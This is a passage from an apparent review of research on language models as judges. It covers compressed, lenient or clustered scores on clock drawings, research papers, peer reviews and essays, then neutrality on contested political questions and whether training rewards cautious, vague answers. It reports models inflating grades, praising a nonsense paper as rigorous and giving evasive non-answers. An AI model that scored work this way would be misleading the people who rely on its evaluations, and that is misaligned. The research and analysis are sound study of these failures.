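Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to current models. The result for fives only partly supports this. Thirty example pictures more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy on them, which suggests that much of the problem was that GPT-5 lacked information about where the scorers drew the line between 4 and 5. The zeros support the conclusion better, since GPT-5 still scored about three in five of them too high even with examples. The same errors toward the middle of the scale also appeared in scores for 386 drawings from Thai patients, so they are not limited to the American survey.

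### Research papers on a four-star scale

Models can also avoid only one end of the scale. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national assessment that helps determine government funding for university research. Panels of academics grade each publication from 1* (recognised nationally) through 2* (recognised internationally) and 3* (internationally excellent) to 4* (world-leading). Thelwall (2024), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, gave ChatGPT-4 the REF criteria and 51 of his own articles, which he had already graded. To cover the whole scale, he included articles that journals had rejected and some that he had thought too weak to submit.

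ChatGPT graded each article 15 times, in a new chat each time. When Thelwall first had it grade many articles in one chat, it gave long runs of the same score and seemed to base each score partly on the previous articles.

Of the 765 scores, 66.5% were 3* and 26.0% were 4*. ChatGPT never gave a 1* and scored below 3* only 2.5% of the time, whereas Thelwall put 53% of the articles below 3*. He gives the model's average as 3*, but his table of scores implies 3.26. His own grades averaged 2.75. The model's scores differed from his grades by 0.80 on average, which is more than the 0.73 that would have resulted from giving every article a 2.75.

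The scores still contained some information. A single round correlated with Thelwall's grades at 0.28 on average, and the mean of all 15 rounds correlated at 0.51. Two rounds of ChatGPT correlated with each other at only 0.25, so much of the weakness of single scores was random variation that averaging removed. Averaging did not change the overall level of the scores, and the typical error stayed at 0.80. The model also distinguished poorly among the better papers. For the 34 articles Thelwall graded 2.5* or higher, the correlation of the averaged scores fell to 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

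Thelwall also tested a fake paper, which he made by changing two words throughout a rejected article so that it compared the citation impact of human and squirrel surgeons. He would have graded the original 1.5*, but ChatGPT gave the fake 4* and praised its rigorous methodology. One paper is weak evidence, but a model that avoided extreme scores would be unlikely to give this one 4*. After reading ChatGPT's reports, Thelwall concluded that it relied mainly on authors' own claims about originality, significance and rigour. Authors seldom describe their work as minor, so a model that accepts their claims is unlikely to give the lowest scores.

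*Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, 2024) followed up with the same 51 articles, using three OpenAI models and averaging 30 scores for each article. GPT-3.5-turbo's average score was 2.49 from titles alone, 2.75 with abstracts added and 3.03 with most of the text. The same model's average was therefore below, equal to or above Thelwall's average of 2.75, depending on how much text it had. In some reports, the stated reason for not giving a higher grade was a lack of evidence.

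GPT-4o did best. Its averages, based on titles and abstracts, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with Thelwall's grades, but they were very compressed. To put them on his scale, he had to multiply them by 2.05 and subtract 3.4, so a model average of 3.0 became 2.75 and one of 3.5 became almost 3.8. The 2.05 is the slope of his grades on the model's scores, while the calibration slope is the slope of the model's scores on his grades. If the ordinary correlation was also about 0.68, the calibration slope was 0.68² / 2.05, or about 0.23, and the model's averages had about a third of the spread of his grades.

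The conversion reduced the typical error from 0.62 to 0.50. Thelwall fitted it to the same articles he used to measure the error, so it would probably be less accurate on new ones. Both studies also rest on one researcher's opinion of his own work in a single field. His opinion may be wrong, but that would not explain why two thirds of ChatGPT-4's scores were the same grade.

### Arguments and chatbot answers

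Rewording the guidelines alone could change which score GPT-3.5 favoured. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rate about 300 arguments from online debates as low, medium or high on 15 qualities, such as clarity and credibility. Human experts had used the three ratings almost equally often, but GPT-3.5, given the same guidelines, strongly favoured "medium". Given a simplified version written for students, it chose "high" more often. The students also chose "high" more often than the experts did.

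PaLM 2's ratings were distributed much like the human ones. However, it gave no rating in about 23% of cases, mostly because of content policies on offensive or graphic arguments, so the comparison is inexact. GPT-3.5 gave no rating in about 1% of cases. Its ratings moved from "medium" to "high" when only the guidelines changed, which a fixed aversion to extreme ratings would not explain.

Later models also give some scores more often than others. Li and colleagues examined how five model judges used a 1-to-5 scale to grade chatbot answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of them a 5. Mistral Small gave more 4s than human graders did, and GPT-4o also leaned towards 4.

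These preferences persisted when the researchers listed the score descriptions in reverse or random order, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. On the two test sets with human marks, each change altered between 16% and 25% of GPT-4o's scores but left their overall distribution roughly the same. For the small Qwen3-8B, between 28% and 46% of scores changed, and the distribution shifted more than the other models' did.

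The score a model gives most often is fairly stable under changes of format, but a single scored sample answer in the prompt can override it. When the sample had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give similar scores to the answers they were grading. A sample with a score of 5 did not raise scores in the same way, and it brought the models' scores closest to the human marks.

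### Peer review

Researchers review each other's conference submissions and usually give each paper an overall rating. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, which makes it convenient for comparing human and machine ratings.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, took 50 random submissions to ICLR 2026, in the versions the human reviewers had read. GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL each reviewed them under the conference's guidelines. The table gives the average ratings and the correlation between each model's ratings and the average human rating of each paper.

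| Reviewer | 21 accepted papers | 29 rejected papers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.18 | 3.65 | – |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.13 |

GPT-5's ratings were about 2.5 points too high on average, but they tracked quality. The published figures imply that its ratings had a calibration slope of about 0.5 and about four fifths of the spread of the human averages. Llama's ratings were almost useless. Their standard deviation for the rejected papers was 0.19, so nearly all of those ratings must have been 8s.

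GPT-5 gave papers high ratings despite finding many faults in them. Its reviews raised a median of 36 concerns per paper, compared with 11 in a human review. Even when adjusted for length, they covered about as many of the human reviewers' concerns as another human review did. GPT-5 found 46% of the concerns classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones. An author who read only the text of such a review would expect a lower rating than GPT-5 gave. But when a model lists dozens of faults in every paper, it is hard to tell which ones should lower the rating.

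In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. On average, it rated papers between 6 and 7 at almost every level of quality. Ratings above 5 lean towards acceptance, so the model would have recommended many papers that people turned down. The researchers used one human review of each paper, set aside from the rest, to measure quality. A single review is a noisy measure, so it understates how much ratings rise with quality. Even so, the remaining human ratings rose clearly with it, while GPT-4o's hardly did.

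*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports much the same for older papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. Models mostly gave ratings of 5 to 8, and papers with a human average of 2.5 or lower received at least a 3. The study calls 5 to 8 the middle range, although most of it lies above the midpoint of a ten-point scale. The models agreed more closely with human ratings on strong papers, as one would expect if they were lenient.

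Human reviewers who use language models show a weaker version of the pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for typical LLM vocabulary in reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Among reviews of the same paper, those with substantial LLM text gave ratings about a quarter of a point higher than the others. The gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points for the weakest papers and close to zero for good ones. GPT-4o, reviewing on its own, rated papers with little LLM text 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers did. Reviewers who use these tools may differ from those who don't, such as in how long they spend on a paper, so the models may not have caused the quarter-point gap.

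GPT-4o was harsh in a different role. At ICLR, a senior researcher reads each paper's reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting it. Given the human reviews of 230 papers, GPT-4o recommended accepting 44 (19%), whereas the conference had accepted 47%. The conference had accepted all 44. The tasks differ, because GPT-4o read a paper in one and people's criticisms of a paper in the other, but together the results make it hard to call GPT-4o simply generous to authors.

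### Student essays

Models' essay marks can be both compressed and too low. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. The models received either just the scale and the names of the qualities to be marked, or the full marking guidelines. All five marked too low on average in every collection. With the short prompt, GPT-OSS-120B marked essays by American school students 1.47 points too low on a six-point scale. In Lyu and Thompson's audit of office work, the same model marked slightly too high.

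Llama-3.1-70B matched the human marks most closely. On essays by learners of English, it marked grammar about a point too low on a scale from 1 to 5, but cohesion only 0.12 points too low with the short prompt. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model, which had no information about the writers, may have held them to the standard of a native speaker. If so, it marked severely because it lacked context that the human markers had.

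Llama's marks also had a narrower spread than the human ones on every quality measured. On the American essays, the standard deviation was 1.01 for the human marks, 0.72 for the model's marks with the short prompt and 0.91 with the full guidelines. The published agreement figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the model's marks and the human ones under both prompts. So with the guidelines, the model used more of the scale but didn't get much better at telling good essays from bad ones. On the learners' essays, the guidelines instead narrowed the spread of the grammar marks from 0.54 to 0.37.

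Training on human marks does not remove central tendency either. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra training on 480 marked essays to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The published results sort the essays into low, medium and high bands. The model chose the right band for 78% of the essays and was two bands off for only two of them, but it placed 42.3% of the low essays and 27.0% of the high ones in the medium band.

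Errors on essays in the outer bands can again only move them inward, so it is more informative to compare the moves into and out of the middle band. Gemma raised 562 essays from low to medium and lowered 268 from medium to low. It lowered 1,134 from high to medium and raised 721 from medium to high. If two markers used each band as often as each other and disagreed at random, about as many essays would move out of the middle as into it. Here the middle band grew from 54.3% to 60.1% of the essays, a clear but small effect.

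The compression varied with the writer's first language. Gemma lowered 48% of the high-band essays by Japanese speakers, compared with 14% of those by German speakers. In the low band, it raised 52% of the essays by speakers of the four European languages and 34% of those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Gayed could not determine the reason. The model may respond to stylistic features that come from the writer's first language, or the German speakers in the high band may have written better essays than the Japanese speakers, since each band covers a range of marks.

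*MADRAG* (2026) tested ways of getting a model to match extreme human marks on essays. Showing the model similar essays with their human marks helped most, while a debate between several model instances helped much less. The benefit of examples agrees with the clock-drawing audit. The test probably overstates the problem, because it selected essays that at least one human marker had given the lowest or highest mark. Sunkavalli's comparison of two independent markers suggests that some of those marks were accidents, which a good judge should not reproduce.

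### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main results by pattern. Several judges show more than one.

| Task and source | Judge | What happened to the scores | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock drawings, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5 and three others | Worst drawings too high, best too low | Central tendency |
| TOEFL essays, Gayed | Gemma 3 with extra training | Middle band too large | Mild central tendency |
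| Arguments, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | GPT-3.5, expert guidelines | Strong preference for "medium" | Central tendency or clustering |
| Arguments, same source | GPT-3.5, simplified guidelines | More "high" ratings | Leniency |
| Conference papers, Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | About 2.5 points too high | Leniency, some compression |
| Conference papers, same source | Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL | Averages close to 8 for good and bad papers | Clustering and leniency |
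| Conference papers, Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4o | Between 6 and 7 on average at almost every level of quality | Clustering and leniency |
| Research articles, Thelwall | ChatGPT-4 | Two thirds 3*, never 1* | Clustering and leniency |
| Chatbot answers, Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | More than half 5s | Clustering at the top |
| Chatbot answers, same source | GPT-4o, Mistral Small | Preference for 4 | Clustering |
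| Student essays, Kucia and colleagues | Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS | Too low; narrow spread in the best model | Severity, with compression |

Some of these labels depend on the items as much as on the judge. Llama 4 Scout looks lenient at ICLR because human reviewers there seldom average as high as 8. If half the papers had deserved a 10, the same 8s would have been too low for the best papers and too high for the worst, and would have looked like central tendency. Only the clock-drawing audit used items balanced across the whole scale, so it gives the fairest test of whether a judge avoids both ends.

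In that audit, GPT-5 shifted scores inward mostly at the two ends of the scale. Its errors on drawings in the middle were small and split fairly evenly between too high and too low. This pattern differs from a pull towards one favourite score. When GPT-5 reviewed conference papers, it rated both good and bad ones too high. A label such as "central tendency" or "leniency" therefore describes how a model scores on a particular task and scale, and is a poor guide to how it will score something else.

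## Contested questions: neutral when answering, decisive when judging

Researchers can compare a judge's scores for search results and essays with human marks. But many questions that people ask chatbots have no agreed answer, such as whether a law is good for the country, or whether a father who stopped to help a stranger caused what happened to his son later that day. Models that call such questions debatable when asked directly usually pick a winner when they judge two opposing answers. A model with a general reluctance to take sides should be neutral in both cases.

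### Ten datasets and five models

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) compiled about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers, from ten datasets. Where they knew how a group of people had answered, they generally kept questions on which at most 70% agreed. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the small Mistral 7B. The prompts let the models choose either side or a neutral option such as "debatable" or "both". The last column shows how often they chose the neutral option, averaged over the five models.

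| Subject | Questions | Example | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate topics | 100 | Are DACA and the DREAM Act (US measures for immigrants who arrived as children) good for America? | 95% |
| Matters of taste | 100 | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? | 94% |
| Unsolved questions | 84 | Are there parallel universes? | 91% |
| Conflicting evidence on the web | 100 | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? | 88% |
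| Etiquette in 75 countries | 100 | Is it proper to give gifts with both hands or only the right hand? | 68% |
| Everyday social rules | 100 | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? | 68% |
| Moral dilemmas | 43 | Should one patient undergo a paralysing procedure to save four others? | 65% |
| Personal conflicts from Reddit | 100 | Is the writer wrong not to like a Valentine's gift? | 64% |
| Causes | 78 | Did the father who stopped to help cause his son's injury? | 41% |
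| Gaps in short stories | 100 | Which of two events better explains the ending? | 29% |

How often the models answer neutrally depends more on the subject than on how much people disagree. A hundred people had judged each story gap and split over it, yet four of the five models gave neutral answers to only 8 to 26% of the gaps. All five were neutral on at least 90% of the debate topics. The models seem to give balanced answers to political questions but answer story puzzles as if they had a right answer, even when people disagree on the solution.

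The prompt also mattered. When it contained only the question, with no mention of a neutral option, GPT-4o's share of neutral answers fell from 73% to 21% on personal conflicts and from 85% to 31% on questions with conflicting evidence. But GPT-4o was still neutral on 89% of the matters of taste and 78% of the debate topics. Radharapu and colleagues' conclusion that models do not naturally adopt a neutral stance is therefore too sweeping for GPT-4o, the only model in this comparison.

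### The same models as judges and debaters

To give the judges something to judge, each model wrote a text of up to 100 words for either side of every question. Another copy of the model acted as a critic and made sure that neither text conceded the argument. The researchers then counted neutrality differently for each role:

- Answering: the share of replies that chose the neutral option.
- Pointwise judging: the share of questions on which the two texts, scored separately out of 10, received the same score.
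- Pairwise judging: the share of ties when the judge saw both texts and could declare a tie.
- Debate: the share of ties after two copies of the model had argued for three rounds and a third had acted as judge.

These are the averages for each model, with equal weight for each dataset:

| Model | Answering | Pointwise judging | Debate | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 8% | 6% |
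| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 36% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 38% | 23% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 29% | 62% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 38% | 13% |
| All five | 70% | 39% | 33% | 6% |

Every model was far less neutral as a pairwise judge than when answering. Llama-3.1-70B gave a neutral answer to 94% of the debate topics, but declared a tie between the two sides on only 0.3% of them.

On average, Claude is about as neutral when answering as when scoring texts separately, but it is neutral on different questions. On debate topics, its share of neutral results fell from 90% when answering to 18% when scoring, while on story gaps it rose from 17% to 82%. Two texts can get the same score because they are equally well written, so a tie between separately scored texts is weak evidence that a model is neutral on the issue.

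Radharapu and colleagues report that debate does not preserve neutrality. Models were less neutral when judging debates than when answering, but every model declared more ties after a debate than in ordinary pairwise judging. On the unsolved questions, Llama-3.1-8B never declared a tie when it compared two short texts, but declared one 67% of the time after a debate. The debates used different prompts and longer exchanges, so it is unclear whether reading each side's replies caused the increase.

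### A facade of neutrality?

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that current training may create "only a facade of neutrality", meaning that models are balanced mainly when they answer questions themselves and lose this balance when they judge or debate.

The judges, however, were prompted to choose the better response, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, not to decide which side was right. A teacher with no opinion on school uniforms can still decide which of two pupils argued better about them, and that choice would not be evidence of a hidden opinion. When the researchers read the judges' explanations, they noticed that the models prioritized reasoning and presentation over the side taken.

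In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the texts with bare answers such as "yes" and "no" and had GPT-4o judge those. Ties rose from 18% to 98% on debate topics and from 11% to 99% on personal conflicts. A judge that favoured one side should have picked it here too, since the side was all it could see. The researchers attribute the ties to the answers being so short, and when GPT-4o scored the bare answers separately, it gave 584 of the 600 on debate topics a 1 out of 10. So a tie may only mean that both answers were useless. Yet on story gaps, where GPT-4o treated the question as having a solution, it declared a tie between bare answers only 7% of the time. On balance, the experiment suggests that its verdicts on debate topics depended mostly on the texts.

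Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers had each judge rule on debates between other models, and the share of ties hardly changed. They infer that a judge's stance is probably inherent, however persuasive the debaters are. But a stable share of ties only shows that a judge is about equally willing to name a winner each time. It could name different winners in different debates without changing that share.

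The verdicts give some evidence of real leanings. In moral dilemmas, the judges often favoured saving more lives. When scientific results were mixed, as on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, they tended to say "no". On some American political disputes, they relied on constitutional precedent. Without counts, these examples don't show how often the side mattered more than the quality of the argument. A better test would pair a strong text with a weak one, switch which side had the strong text, and check whether the verdict switched too.

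The pointwise figures exaggerate the loss of neutrality because they count any gap between the two texts' scores as taking a side. Both texts usually scored high, and the gap averaged 1.13 points. Random variation alone can produce a gap. If a judge rates both texts alike, independently giving each an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3, the scores will match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The measure would then count the judge as taking a side on 42% of the questions.

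The pairwise result is harder to dismiss, because the judges could declare a tie and rarely did. Whether their choices depended on the position or the writing, their verdicts are a poor substitute for the opinions of a divided public. On the datasets with several human answers per question, pairwise verdicts matched the split in human answers less closely than pointwise scores did.

### Swedish proposals in 2026

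Those five models date from 2024 or earlier. In 2026, researchers and journalists tested newer ones on political questions.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied six models ahead of the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 107 policy proposals, mostly from online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and combined each with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, letters and policy briefs. They wrote neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of every request, which made 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 in all.

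Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into six classes: only for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The table shows how many proposals had at least half of a model's texts in the same class when the request was neutral. No model had a majority of texts against any proposal.

| Model | Only for | Mostly for | Neutral | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
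| GPT Chat Latest (OpenAI) | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

OpenAI's model was by far the most neutral, but it usually argued a side when asked. It refused only 0.2% of all requests. When the request explicitly favoured a proposal, 83% of the model's texts supported it, and when the request opposed one, 98% opposed it.

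Some of the supposedly neutral requests were not neutral, though. The researchers' example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A one-sided essay is a reasonable response, and a balanced one arguably fails to do what the user asked. Requests like this may also explain why no model had a majority against any proposal. The counts also depend on one model's classifications, and two people had not yet finished checking a sample of 540.

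Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) has a headline that doesn't fit the table well, since DeepSeek mostly wrote one-sided texts on 38 proposals. The headline's middle ground is based on averages. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from −2 (only against) to +2 (only for) and averaged the scores for each proposal, so a result near zero can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel out. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 against, and refused three times. Its average was −0.46, not far from the middle, though two thirds of the texts it wrote took a side.

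The researchers then compared these averages with the positions of Sweden's eight parties, which the questionnaires record as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The Social Democrats were nominally the closest party to every model, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. No model was close to any party in absolute terms. The distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92 points, and a model that wrote only balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party.

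Balance and moderation are different, though easily confused. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, points out that political moderates also take positions, while neutral writing takes none, "left, right, or middle". For example, a text that argues for a small tax cut is moderate but one-sided.

### American questions in 2026

The *Washington Post* tested chatbots on controversial American questions in June 2026 and got a quite different result for OpenAI. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the balanced one, presenting both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

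Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other chatbots, but Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* notes that Grok still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. On trans rights, Grok took only right-leaning positions, which The Decoder reads as a sign that someone deliberately adjusted its answers on that subject.

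Direct voting advice is a separate matter. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) is a Princeton study of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, recruited in the last days before the midterm elections. They asked ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

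Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate outright. Both came with memory on, so testing only with memory off would have missed them. One participant, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, received an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

An answer can favour one side without endorsing anyone. When a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for, the judges rated an answer −1.5 with memory off. Across all the questions, memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The researchers call these results preliminary. The shift seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources did not differ substantially.

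ChatGPT's restraint may not extend to other chatbots or other ways of asking. A few days earlier, McQue (2026) had reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

### Why the tests disagree about OpenAI

In the Swedish test, OpenAI's model was the most neutral of six and Gemini came second. In the *Post*'s test, Gemini was the most balanced and ChatGPT usually leaned left. The tests differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

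The task is probably the most important difference. Bruinsma and colleagues asked for speeches, letters and briefs about a specific proposal, whereas the *Post* looked at how chatbots responded to controversial political questions. Other tests require the model to state an opinion. In one, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), chatbots had to take positions on statements from Danish candidate questionnaires, and the researchers concluded that chatbots are biased. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticises an earlier study of this kind for using a prompt so restrictive that, unlike in normal use, the model never declined to give an opinion. The GPT-4o experiment with the neutral option shows how large such effects can be.

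The wording and the country differed too. The Swedish requests were in Swedish and covered topics from taxes to aviation, including many proposals that few people outside Sweden argue about. American controversies appear far more often in the text that models learn from, usually alongside each party's arguments.

The two scoring schemes could also give the same text different results. Bruinsma and colleagues counted a text as neutral if it balanced the arguments, but also if it was only descriptive or was unclear. The *Post* looked at whether the arguments in an answer were left-leaning, right-leaning or both. A description that mentioned only points popular on the left could be neutral on the Swedish scheme and left-leaning on the American one. The Swedish scheme also counts a text wholly in favour of a tax cut and one wholly in favour of a tax rise as "only for", so the Swedish table does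 not measure whether texts lean left or right.

Finally, the Swedish test used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the American one used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bruinsma and colleagues also reached the models through a programming interface, and the Algorithms+Elections Project notes that public chatbots add their own instructions and tools. It would therefore be a mistake to treat either result as a fixed trait of OpenAI's models.

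### Fair neutrality and evasion

None of these tests shows whether a neutral answer was a good one. For that, one needs an account of what neutrality is for.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". People on each side of an issue judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer is the one that the largest possible share of each side approves, provided that the share is the same on every side. People can approve an answer without agreeing with it, and it can include other views as well as theirs.

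An invented example shows how the two conditions work. Suppose three answers to a question about the death penalty receive these approval rates:

| Answer | Opponents of the death penalty | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly argues for abolition | 90% | 50% |
| Gives the best case for each side | 65% | 65% |
| Says only that opinions differ | 30% | 30% |

The first answer has the highest average approval, 70%, but the sides don't approve of it equally. The third gets equal approval but is nearly useless. Stray's standard therefore selects the second. Requiring equal approval rules out slanted answers, and requiring the highest equal approval also rules out evasive ones, which a simple count of neutral answers can't do.

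Real users seem to value the same kind of answer. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and his coauthors found that people considered answers less biased and of higher quality when the prompt told the model to be neutral. Users saw one answer about the death penalty as left-leaning because it called abolition fair and left out victims' families and deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states remain divided, which would have informed a reader even without a verdict.

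Stray argues that a neutral model may still change people's opinions, because if one side has better evidence, that evidence should persuade them. A developer could train a model to leave voting intentions unchanged, but the model would have to hide facts or argue against them to keep people from changing their minds, even for good reasons.

The main difficulty with his standard is that some questions divide the public although the evidence strongly supports one answer. People on the mistaken side may not approve of an answer that says so, and a model that sought equal approval could then soften the facts. Broadcasters faced a version of this problem under the US Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports the objection that this kind of neutrality risks false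 equivalence and gives fringe views equal time. It also reports a widespread belief that many stations responded by avoiding controversial subjects.

A defender of Stray can answer that including a view fairly is different from endorsing it. An answer about Adam and Eve can explain what believers hold and why, and then say what historical evidence exists. That helps when people will approve of an answer that describes their view fairly but reaches a conclusion they dislike, but some won't. Stray offers the standard as a default for cases where we lack more specific knowledge. It suits disputes over values better than disputes over facts.

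The standard also depends on who counts as a side. If a small group with an eccentric view has to approve of answers as often as everyone else, it can keep the score of any sensible answer low. Partly because of difficulties like these, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers should approximate it instead.

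Whether a neutral answer is fair or evasive therefore depends on what is in dispute:

- When people agree on the facts and weigh them differently, as they may over the death penalty, a good answer sets out the strongest case for each side and leaves the choice to the reader. "It's debatable" on its own is evasive.
- When nobody knows the answer, as with parallel universes, the model should say so and explain what is missing. Equal space for "yes" and "no" would suggest that the matter is one of opinion.
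- When the evidence clearly favours one answer, the model should give that answer, however many people reject it. It can still describe the other view accurately.
- When the answer varies from place to place, as with laws on alcohol, a definite answer for the user's own country is more useful than a survey of the disagreement. Radharapu and colleagues use this example to acknowledge that disagreement alone does not make neutrality appropriate.

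By this standard, some of the one-sided answers in the *Post*'s test may not be faults. One of its questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and a developer could reasonably want a model to say no.

A model judging two essays on immigration should not favour either policy, but it should favour the essay with better evidence and clearer reasoning. If it gives both essays a 7 to avoid appearing partisan, it has failed to judge which is better argued. It fails just as badly if it gives the higher mark to whichever essay supports its own side, even though that judgement is decisive.

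## Training may reward caution

A common explanation for middle-of-the-road answers is that alignment training teaches them. This could happen in three ways. Developers tell models to stay neutral on contested questions. The people who compare replies during training may dislike a firm wrong answer more than a vague one. And preference training may concentrate probability on the replies that were already most likely.

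These explanations predict different patterns. Rules about neutrality should affect political and moral answers much more than essay marks. If training discourages firmly stated errors, hedged wording should appear on any subject. Concentrated probabilities should make a model repeat its most probable reply or score, which may not be moderate.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, the *Model Spec*, and trains them to follow it. The table shows how the October 2025 version treated different kinds of question.

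| Question | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | The position with the strongest scientific support |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Laws, social norms and cultural views, without a stance |
| Should taxes on the wealthy go up? | Arguments on both sides |
| Should slavery be legal? | A clear statement that it is wrong |
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | "Yes, of course they should!" |

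The document called for balance on open questions of value and firm answers elsewhere. It instructed the model to avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" where no valid opposing view exists. It also treated refusing to discuss a polarising subject as a way of pursuing an agenda, because silence favours the status quo.

None of this requires middling marks. In one example, a user asks the model to score a proof of Pythagoras' theorem from 1 to 5. The right response is a 5, and consistency means giving that score whether the student's name is Mike or Maria.

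OpenAI updated its Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and revised it more thoroughly on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as reorganised around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent". According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user prefers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

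Anthropic's rules resemble OpenAI's. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, not to share its own opinions on them. It also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy. Anthropic's test of even-handedness, released in November 2025, gives a model matching requests from opposing political sides. It measures whether the model helps both sides equally well, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and how often it refuses. A model that refused every political request would treat both sides alike but fail on refusals.

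In July 2025 President Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. This gives companies that want federal contracts another reason to train their models to avoid partisan answers.

Rules like these fit much of the evidence on contested questions. Radharapu and colleagues tested models from four developers and found that, on average, they were far more neutral on debate topics than on gaps in short stories, where developers have no political reason for caution. But the models were also neutral on 94% of the questions about taste. Either the developers wanted neutrality there too, or training on political questions also made the models neutral on harmless ones.

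The rules explain scores much less well. In the clock-drawing audit, GPT-5 still avoided zeros after the researchers removed the medical wording, so the audit offers little support for the idea that training a model to be very careful about sensitive subjects can also make it avoid harsh marks.

### Why raters might prefer a vague reply

Suppose a rater checks a model's factual answers. The 2025 *Model Spec* ranked the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. How often a model should hedge depends on both this order and how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, as two invented sets of points show.

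| Outcome | Equal steps | Heavy penalty for confident errors |
|---|---|---|
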